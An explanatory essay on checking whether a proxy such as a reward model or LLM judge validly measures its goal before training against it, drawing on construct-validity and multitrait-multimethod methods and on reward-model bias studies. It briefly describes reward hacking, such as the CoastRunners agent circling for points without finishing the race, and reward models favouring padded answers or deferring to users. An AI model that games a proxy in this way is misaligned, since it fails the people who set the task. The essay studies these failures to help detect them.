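# Checking whether a proxy measures its intended goal before optimizing against it

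## What it means for a proxy to be wrong from the start

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. In two examples from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, schools track test scores because they cannot measure a pupil's education directly, and universities count citations because good research is hard to measure. AI developers depend on proxies more than most people do. A standard way to improve an AI system is to score its outputs and adjust the system until the scores rise, so the developers get more of whatever the score measures.

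Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers questions correctly. It builds an automatic grader that gives high marks to long answers and low marks to short ones, regardless of whether they are correct. Training against this grader would produce a long-winded chatbot. The fault exists before any training starts, and anyone could find it by comparing the marks with a list of correct answers.

Real graders have come close to this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model (a model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer) on human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Across sets of eight answers to the same question, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model picked the answer people had preferred in 61.5% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They then removed training examples until longer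 answers won no more often than shorter ones. A reward model trained on the rest picked the preferred answer in only 52.6% of pairs, though some of that drop may come from having less data. On a second dataset, of technical questions, the rebalanced model still reached 61.9% with almost no correlation between score and length, so a reward model can learn something besides length from human preferences.

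Those labels recorded what people liked, not what was correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favor correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but usually chose the right one when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, instead gave padded answers lower scores even when they were correct. All five models tested showed a length effect in one direction or the other.

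### Repeatable and still unrelated

A goal is what people want to bring about, such as a chatbot that helps its users. A construct is the attribute they would need to measure to know whether they had succeeded, such as helpfulness or reasoning ability. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so every score for one is an inference.

Two properties of such a score are easy to confuse. Reliability is agreement between repeated or near-identical measurements, whatever it is that they measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. Here is the length grader again, giving one point per hundred words to four invented answers:

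| Answer | Words | Score, first run | Score, second run | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 200 | 2 | 2 | no |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3 | no |
| D | 400 | 4 | 4 | yes |

The two runs agree perfectly, so reliability is as high as it can be. Correct and wrong answers both average 2.5 points, so the correlation between score and correctness is exactly zero. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the grader scores the correct answer higher in two of the four pairs, which is no better than chance, and more runs would not change this.

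### How comparisons become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose an answer with score a over an answer with score b with probability exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. The developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They then train the policy, which is the AI system seen as a rule for producing outputs. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores, usually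 with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

The fitting step matches the model to raters' choices, without reference to correctness or helpfulness. If raters picked the longer answer more often than not, for whatever reason, a model that uses length will fit their choices better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. The comparisons also have weaknesses. *Lecture 8*, from the website of a textbook on RLHF, points out that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on framing. Preferences also have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number.

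A learned reward model is one kind of reward signal, the score that training pushes a system to raise. Developers also use test suites and other automatic checks, LLM judges, and rubrics. *Reward Signals*, a university lecture, rates automatic checks as exact but narrow, since they suit little besides mathematics and code. LLM judges are large language models prompted to grade another model's outputs. A rubric's reward is a weighted sum of criteria, which an LLM judge usually grades one by one, according to *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. Switching to another kind of signal does not remove the length problem. In one rubric-based training setup that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of those criteria, and outputs grew longer.

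### Goodhart's law and the proxy with nothing to lose

Most writing on bad proxies starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

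- Regressional: picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also picks for the proxy's errors, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the relationship people saw in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
- Causal: the person using the metric intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering the grade book.
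- Adversarial: somebody else with different goals breaks the link, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which their paper expands on, also starts with a proxy that people had "observed to correlate" with the goal. The grader in the table has no such relationship with its goal, so optimization cannot cause one to collapse.

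In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the clearest reason to count a proxy that is wrong from the start as a separate kind of failure. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they would not call this reward hacking (the usual term for a system scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the goal), because the negative was never a good proxy. So they require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as the system before training or ordinary human behaviour. Reward hacking then means that optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

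The remedies also differ, which seems the stronger reason. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a developer can increase true reward by optimizing the proxy while penalizing departures from the base policy. The penalty must be heavier when the proxy is more weakly correlated with true reward. The guarantee requires some correlation, so optimizing the length grader gently makes answers slightly longer but no more correct.

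There are objections to treating invalid proxies as separate from Goodhart failures. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, traces all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about what causes what. A person may have learned the wrong relationship from the beginning, learned a correct one that later stopped applying, or broken a correct one by acting on it. On this view, an invalid proxy is an ordinary Goodhart failure with an early cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favor length, and selecting for length then makes answers longer without improving them.

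Whether a proxy tracks its goal also depends on the cases used to check it. If the verdicts on answers A and C in the table were swapped, so that the two longest answers were the correct ones, the same grader would get all four pairs right, with a correlation of 0.89. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar effect in AI judges that compare answers to questions about images and tend to favour the more informative answer. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When that share was raised to half, they did barely better than guessing.

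Old examples are just as hard to classify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. The score may never have measured racing, or it may have measured racing among people who were trying to race and stopped doing so under optimization.

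A proxy is wrong from the start when the evidence developers could gather before optimizing does not support reading its scores as a measure of the construct. A grader can meet this definition even if its scores correlate with the goal overall, for example if the correlation disappears among answers of equal length. Requiring no correlation anywhere would leave the category nearly empty, because people seldom adopt a measure that tracks nothing at all. Some cases of causal Goodhart also fit the looser definition, but this overlap is harmless because the category is meant to pick out faults that somebody could have caught early.

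### Testing a measure when there is nothing to test it against

A proxy that is wrong from the start is easy to catch when an answer key exists. Helpfulness, honesty and good judgment have no answer key, and psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out their solution in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after work for an American Psychological Association committee on what research a test needs before publication.

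The familiar way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion. For example, an employer gives applicants a puzzle and later checks who did the job well. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes for which no available criterion is fully adequate. In their example, a psychiatrist rated a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter, and they saw no reason to think this a better sign of rigidity than the test being validated. The psychiatrist's rating was itself a fallible measure, and human ratings of AI answers are fallible in much the same way.

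They replaced the single criterion with what they called a nomological network, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or there is nothing to test. If a test measures the construct, these laws can be used to predict what its scores should and should not be related to.

Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest. Correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against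 ambition. No single result is conclusive, but together they support the anxiety interpretation.

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. This is a weakness, because a test's developer can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to find a better theory, and they insist that any revised theory be tested on new data. Their rule is stricter for people who only want to use a test. The burden of proof is on the test, and people should not use it if the evidence is negative.

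The approach also allows a measure to become a better standard than the one that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed roughly with how hot things felt. The readings then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into more physical laws, so people came to trust them over touch. A good automatic grader could in principle become a better standard than the human raters whose choices trained it, but only if evidence from elsewhere in the network supported it.

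Consistency alone does not show that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and Cronbach and Meehl note that high agreement among a test's items can even lower its validity. They give more weight to the effects of an intervention. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning when their schoolwork also improves, but little when it does not.

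An experiment by Fein and colleagues applies the same logic to reward models. A sound grader should rank a plain correct answer first, then a correct answer that opens with an expression of doubt, then a wrong answer with the same expression of doubt, and a confident wrong answer last. All five reward models broke this order by scoring confident wrong answers above doubtful wrong ones, a flaw the experiment could detect without training a policy.

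### What data from before training can show

Distinguishing the two failures is useful in practice because, before training, developers can already find evidence that a proxy is invalid. They can compare it with other measures, measure several constructs with several methods each, search for outputs that make it err, or check it against held-out human judgments.

Data collected before optimization may not show that optimizing a proxy will break its link to the goal. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, so speed would pass a check. When reinforcement learning maximized speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the human-like base policy. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition,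 a proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, and a sample drawn from that policy contains none of them.

More data of the same kind may not help much either. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result of optimizing hard for a measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. Two graders could match the goal equally well on a thousand ordinary answers and differ only in a large, rare error that none of those answers triggers.

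## Convergent and discriminant validation: what a proxy should and should not correlate with

Usually the easiest way to look for an invalid proxy is to compare its scores with other measures. A helpfulness grader's scores should correlate with independent measures of helpfulness (convergent validity), and there should be evidence that they do not simply track something else, such as length (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both kinds of validity, because a test can be invalid if it correlates too strongly with tests of other things.

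Their classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared its subtests with those of the George Washington Mental Alertness Test, which used more conventional intelligence-test material. Campbell and Fiske reprinted the correlations for three subtests from each:

| Social intelligence subtest | Learning ability | Comprehension | Vocabulary |
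|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for names and faces | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Sense of humor | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Recognition of mental states | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The three social subtests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28, while their correlations with the mental alertness subtests averaged 0.36. Sense of humor scores correlated more strongly with vocabulary (0.40) than with recognition of mental states (0.31).

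The social subtests did measure something, but the correlations provided no evidence of a separate social ability. When Campbell and Fiske regrouped the same figures by skill instead of by topic, the two comprehension subtests correlated at 0.48 and the two vocabulary subtests at 0.47. Someone who had seen only the correlations among the social subtests might have called them weak but encouraging.

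### From a definition to a set of predictions

The procedure has four steps, and a developer can follow them for a reward signal much as a psychologist would for a test.

1. Name the construct and its likeliest rivals, meaning other attributes that could produce the same scores. For a helpfulness grader, the rivals might be length, confident tone and agreement with whatever the user already believes.
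2. Predict which correlations should be high and which should be low, before looking at any data. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away an awkward result.
3. Collect all the scores on the same set of answers.
4. Compare them. The grader should correlate more strongly with other measures of helpfulness than with any rival.

Campbell and Fiske thought the definition of a construct already implies which rival constructs it should be distinguished from, since "One cannot define without implying distinctions." Someone who proposes to measure helpfulness presumably thinks it differs from length, and discriminant validation requires them to check whether their measure distinguishes the two.

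Suppose a company tests its helpfulness grader on 200 answers to technical questions. Support staff follow up with each user and rate how far the answer solved the problem. The company also counts the words in each answer and has other staff rate its tone. These results are invented:

| Compared with the grader's scores | Prediction | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up rating | high | 0.45 |
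| Length in words | low | 0.60 |
| Confident tone | low | 0.10 |

The grader's scores correlate more strongly with length than with the follow-up ratings of whether the problem was solved, so the 0.45 correlation with those ratings is weaker evidence for the grader than it looks on its own.

### Why the measures have to be independent

The company could have saved money by replacing the follow-up ratings with a second automatic grader. But if both graders scored long answers higher, their scores would agree even if neither measured helpfulness.

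Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity at opposite ends of a single scale, with reliability as agreement between the most similar methods and validity as agreement between the most different ones. In *Construct Validation in Organizational Behavior Research*, Edwards (2003) applies this to questionnaires, arguing that agreement among several self-reports indicates only reliability because convergent validity requires agreement across different methods.

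On this scale, two differently worded prompts to the same LLM judge sit near the reliability end. An LLM judge and a reward model are somewhat further apart, but if human preferences shaped them both, they may have learned to favor longer responses. An LLM judge and a record of whether the user's code ran are further apart still. Campbell and Fiske recommend choosing methods so that there is no prior reason to expect them to share errors. Where the subject makes this impossible, they advise varying the data sources, observer roles and scoring procedures.

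Using the same method to measure a proxy and a rival construct can also inflate the correlation between them. If one LLM judge rates both helpfulness and tone, a general bias toward an answer may raise both ratings. Separating that effect from a real link between the constructs requires measuring several constructs, each by several methods (a multitrait-multimethod matrix).

### Correcting for unreliability

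Random error weakens correlations. If the follow-up staff are inconsistent, their ratings will correlate poorly with everything, including a perfect grader. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the grader's reliability is 0.81 and the follow-up rating's is 0.64, the square root of their product is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.72 gives a corrected correlation of 0.625. With this much noise, even two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.72.

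Word counts have no measurement error, so length has a reliability of 1, and the correction raises its correlation with the grader only from 0.60 to 0.60 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The gap between the grader's correlations with length and with helpfulness shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04, so most of the original gap came from measurement error in the helpfulness ratings. The result is still bad, because a helpfulness grader should not track length about as well as it tracks helpfulness.

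Developers can easily break the formula's assumptions. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) point out in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that everything in a score besides the construct must be unrelated to both the construct and the errors in the other score. The correction can also produce impossible correlations above 1, and the corrected correlation will be too high if the developer underestimates a measure's reliability.

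A worse problem is that the formula corrects for noise but not for bias. In the classical theory behind it, a "true score" is the average that a measure would give over infinitely many repetitions, and Edwards notes that this average includes systematic errors. If a grader favors long answers on every run, its true scores will favor them too.

### How high is too high?

Researchers have argued for decades about how strongly two measures can correlate before they stop counting as distinct. Under Rönkkö and Cho's definition, which sets no numerical cutoff, two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough for people to regard them as measuring distinct constructs.

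In the organizational research reviewed, researchers generally treated corrected correlations above 0.9 as a problem and those below 0.8 as harmless. Their judgments varied between those values. One group accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another criticized grit as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84.

Rönkkö and Cho also give examples in which any cut-off would mislead. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they are different things with different causes. Two thermometers, one working only above freezing and the other only below, correlate at about 0.45 although both measure temperature. So instead of a single cut-off, they propose grading the problem by the upper end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. Below 0.8 there is no evidence of a problem, from 0.8 to 0.9 it is marginal, from 0.9 to 1 moderate, and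 at 1 or above severe. They want researchers to adjust these grades where theory gives a reason to.

*Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, 2025) lists rival correlation cut-offs of 0.70, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.95 and calls them arbitrary. Some of the support for 0.85 came from a simulation whose designers assumed that a true correlation of 0.75 was acceptable and one of 0.90 was not. A cut-off of 0.85 separated the two almost perfectly because it lies between them. Different assumptions would have favored a different cut-off.

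Their alternative derives its standard from the data. A construct should have more in common with its own measure than with another construct, so the square of the corrected correlation should be smaller than the reliability of either measure. A corrected correlation of 0.625 squares to 0.39, well below reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64. This standard is less arbitrary, but it depends on how noisy the measures are. Two precise scales, each with a reliability of 0.95, would pass with a corrected correlation of 0.97.

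These rules all test whether two scales measure the same thing, but a reward signal has to meet a stricter standard. The invented grader's corrected correlation with length is 0.67, so it passes every cut-off listed and the reliability test, yet it tracks length at least as well as it tracks helpfulness. For a proxy, comparing its correlation with the rival construct to its correlation with the intended one is more useful than applying any fixed cut-off.

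### Length, tone, agreement and order in reward models

Developers can change one feature of a question or an answer, leave the rest alone and see whether a reward model's score changes, which is rarely possible with people. Fein and colleagues did this with their five reward models to test four rival explanations for the scores. They used four sets of questions with known answers, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

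The length test used the plain and padded mathematics answers. The test for confident tone began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and measured how much accuracy dropped against plain wrong answers. The test for agreement with the user included only questions on which the reward model already scored the right answer highest. It measured how often the reward model switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested it.

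| Reward model | Correct beats wrong: plain | Correct beats wrong: padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | Switches to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
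| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

No reward model passed all three tests, and the ranking changes from column to column. The older DeBERTa model did worst on the test of agreement with the user but lost the least accuracy to expressions of doubt, perhaps because it had little accuracy to lose. AllenAI-Llama-8B was among the better models on plain answers, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on padded ones. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model.

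The fourth rival was the order of the options, which should not affect which answer is right. When the options appeared as a plain list, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, and the other four tended to do better if it came first. The size of the effect depended on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between first and last position was 24.3 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Finding no order effect on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that there is none on another.

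Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by finding directions in each model's internal activity that corresponded to length, doubt or position, and subtracting them. This narrowed most of the gaps. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, for instance, the rate at which padded answers beat wrong ones rose from 56.2% to 75.5%.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove because a user's suggestion is sometimes right, and a good grader should benefit from it. On mathematics questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the subtraction and 28% of the time after. Wrong suggestions misled it 89% of the time, up from 76%. Deference to the user and useful information were apparently too closely mixed in this model's internal activity for a simple subtraction to separate them.

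Another approach is to check whether a reward model internally represents each attribute it is supposed to take into account. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into one score. Wang and colleagues froze the model and trained a small classifier on the list to predict human labels for each attribute. In the easier version, with two labels per attribute, the best reward model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model.

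High accuracy here shows that the reward model contains information about an attribute, but not that the score depends on it. For example, a reward model could encode length precisely even if its final layer gives length no weight. Wang and colleagues try to assess this dependence by measuring how close a new answer's list of numbers is to the typical lists for each label. They treat closeness as a sign that the model relies on that attribute. This evidence is less direct than changing an answer and measuring how the score changes.

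Some of the accuracies are also hard to interpret. Two reward models of different sizes both got exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, which would happen if the classifiers had always guessed the more common label.

### Separating a fair correlation with length from a spurious one

Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader's scores can correlate with length without being biased. Length bias is the effect length still has on scores among answers of equal quality.

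A proxy's overall correlation with length can have the opposite sign from its response to length when correctness is held fixed. On RewardBench 2, a standard collection of questions and answers for testing reward models, Fein and colleagues found that scores rose with length for all five models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Yet with correctness held fixed, the four newer models gave padded answers lower scores. A developer who saw only the overall correlations would have concluded that these four models scored answers higher for being long, and might have added a length penalty that made the scoring worse.

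Pooling answers to different questions also confounds the correlation between score and length, because some questions call for longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Those prompts came from a different collection, so the change of method may not explain the whole drop.

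An evaluator can hold quality fixed statistically. In the invented example, suppose longer answers do solve more problems, and length has a corrected correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness. The grader's corrected correlation with helpfulness was 0.625. If length were related to the grader's scores only through helpfulness, and the relationships were linear, the grader should correlate with length at 0.50 × 0.625, or about 0.31. The corrected correlation was 0.67, so more than half of it must come from something else.

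This calculation is unreliable when the measure of quality is noisy. Without the corrections, the two correlations with helpfulness would be 0.40 and 0.45, which predict a correlation with length of 0.18. A grader with no length bias would show an observed correlation of about 0.28, and the developer would wrongly attribute the difference to bias, because the noisy measure accounts for only part of the correlation that quality produces.

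It is safer to hold quality constant by construction, as Fein and colleagues did by padding a correct answer while keeping it correct. They compared both the padded and plain versions with a wrong answer. Even if padding makes a correct solution to a mathematics problem worse than the plain version, the padded solution should still score higher than a wrong one.

This approach works well for arithmetic but much less well for advice or essays, where nobody can be sure that adding 300 words leaves the quality unchanged. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where length is also most likely to matter for legitimate reasons.

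### Rivals that nobody listed

Discriminant validation can only rule out the rival traits that somebody thought to measure. Campbell and Fiske compared this to proving that some object does not exist. A researcher can show that a measure of social poise overlaps little with a measure of aesthetic interests, but the social poise measure might still be a measure of leadership.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores depended slightly on which language model's style an answer resembled, which few developers would have thought to check. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model's writing compared with the others', then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. Automated searches for bad outputs that score well can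 find other unintended correlations like this.

### When the comparison measure is itself in doubt

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) looked at how researchers check LLMs that they use as measuring instruments. They searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 papers with a total of 50 measurement tasks, most of which involved labeling text.

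Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks. For 39 of the other 42, they checked convergence by comparing the LLM's output with another measure of the same concept. They assessed only one kind of validity in 28 of the 42, so more than half must have had only a convergence check. The invented helpfulness grader, with its correlation of 0.45, could have passed such a check without anyone testing how its scores related to length.

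The measures used for comparison were often doubtful too. Eight tasks used an off-the-shelf tool, such as the text-analysis program LIWC, as the standard, and in six of those the researchers had not checked that the tool worked for their purpose. Thirty tasks used human labels or survey answers, but in several cases the researchers did not report how well the human coders agreed. One comparison used 50 posts out of 68,000. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt asked only whether a post was "offensive," so the LLM and the human labelers might have interpreted the word differently.

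The comparison measure may itself be faulty, which is a difficulty for the whole method. If it shares the proxy's fault, the two will agree and the proxy will look valid. If it has some other fault, a good proxy may look bad. When two measures of the same thing disagree, Campbell and Fiske offer three possible explanations: both measures are poor, only one is, or the supposed construct is several different things. For example, helpfulness to a beginner and helpfulness to an expert might need separate graders.

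The usual reply is that no single comparison has to be trustworthy if developers use several measures with different weaknesses, because a shared fault is then an unlikely explanation for their agreement. For example, a confident tone may sway raters, but it doesn't affect whether a program runs. Campbell and Fiske saw validation as part of a continuing effort to improve measures, with each round showing which ones to replace. Edwards likewise treats construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on accumulated evidence.

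The reply seems right, but it depends on the measures having unrelated faults, and reward signals often share a source. A panel of raters, a reward model trained on those raters' choices and an LLM judge trained to please similar people could all agree, yet their agreement might provide little more evidence than the raters' opinion alone. The best protection is to include some cases whose right answer is known in advance, as Fein and colleagues did, though such cases are scarce for helpfulness or good judgment.

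## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

When two ratings from one LLM judge correlate, the attributes may be related, or the judge may just have a general bias toward some answers. Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a trait-method unit, meaning a particular trait (their word for a construct) measured in a particular way. Nobody can tell from the single correlation between two units how much of it comes from a shared trait and how much from a shared method.

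One of the studies they reprint shows how misleading a single method can be. Researchers measured 57 people's attitudes toward their fathers, bosses and peers, using both an interview and a check-list of traits. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated at 0.64, as they should if people have a general attitude toward authority. But interview attitudes toward the boss correlated at −0.10 with check-list attitudes toward the boss, and interview attitudes toward the father correlated at only 0.19 with check-list attitudes toward the boss. Even the interviews alone gave reason to doubt this explanation, since attitudes toward bosses and peers correlated at 0.76, although peers have no authority.

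### Four kinds of correlation

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each, and to correlate every score with every other. The resulting table contains four kinds of correlation:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Reliability diagonal: how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated | Validity diagonal: how well separate measures of one trait agree |
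| Different traits | Same-method triangles: correlations that a shared method can inflate | Different-method triangles: correlations between scores with neither trait nor method in common |

The different-method triangles serve as a baseline. If the validity diagonal is higher than this baseline, sharing a trait makes scores more alike. If the same-method triangles are higher, sharing a method does too.

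Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with an invented matrix of three traits and three methods. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* presents the same numbers as results from an imaginary study of sixth-grade pupils. Trait A is self-esteem, B is self-disclosure (willingness to talk about oneself) and C is locus of control (how far pupils believe they control what happens to them). Method 1 is a written test, method 2 a teacher's rating and method 3 a parent's rating. Reliabilities are in brackets and the validity diagonals are in bold.

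| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (written) | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 (written) | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 (written) | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 (teacher) | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 (teacher) | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 (teacher) | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
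| A3 (parent) | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
| B3 (parent) | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| C3 (parent) | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske judge such a matrix by four criteria. The first concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

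1. The validity values should be significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Here they run from 0.45 to 0.67, so every trait passes for every pair of methods.
2. Each validity value should be higher than the different-method correlations in its own row and column. For locus of control, the written test and the teacher's rating agree at 0.46. The written score correlates with the teacher's ratings of the other two traits at 0.09 and 0.10, and the teacher's rating correlates with the other two written scores at 0.11 and 0.11. All nine validity values pass. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, yet they found that published measures frequently failed it.
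3. A measure should correlate more strongly with other methods' measures of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. The written test passes. Its self-esteem score correlates at 0.57 and 0.56 with the teacher's and parent's ratings of self-esteem, and at 0.51 and 0.38 with the other two written scores. The teacher's ratings fail. The self-esteem rating correlates at 0.57 with the written test and 0.67 with the parent's rating, but at 0.68 with the same teacher's rating of self-disclosure. The parent's ratings fail too.
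4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the methods. In every triangle, self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate more strongly with each other than either does with locus of control, so the matrix passes.

Researchers can estimate the size of a method effect by comparing how strongly two traits correlate when measured by the same method and by different methods. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate at 0.51 when both are measured by the written test, but at 0.22 when the self-disclosure score comes from the teacher instead. Because the traits are the same in both cases, Campbell and Fiske attribute the difference to the shared method.

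That reading assumes the measures are about equally reliable. Here the teacher's rating is slightly more reliable than the written score it replaces. Correcting both correlations for unreliability gives 0.57 and 0.24, so noise does not explain the gap. By the same comparison, the teacher's ratings have a larger method effect than the written test, since their correlation also falls to 0.22, but from 0.68.

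### Courtesy, honesty and a second method

Real matrices often looked worse than the invented one. In 1934 Kelley and Krey published data on schoolchildren's character, using classmates' ratings as one method and a word-association test as the other. Campbell and Fiske reprinted the results for the four most valid of the eight traits. The last column here corrects the agreement for unreliability:

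| Trait | Reliability, peer ratings | Reliability, word association | Agreement between methods | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In the peer ratings, courtesy correlated with honesty at 0.74, and honesty with school drive at 0.78. Someone with only these ratings would have seen four reliable measures and concluded that courteous children are usually honest and hard-working. A school might have felt safe using courtesy as a proxy for honesty.

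The second method removes most of the support for that conclusion. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12, less than rated honesty did with courtesy on the word test (0.14). School drive was the only trait whose two measures correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the other method's measure of a different trait. After correction for unreliability, courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.91 in the peer ratings, so classmates barely distinguished between them.

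We cannot tell from these data which method was at fault. The word-association test was very unreliable, and even the corrected figures would be this low if the test measured something irrelevant and the classmates' ratings were accurate. But the 0.74 is poor evidence about courtesy and honesty until a better second method supports it.

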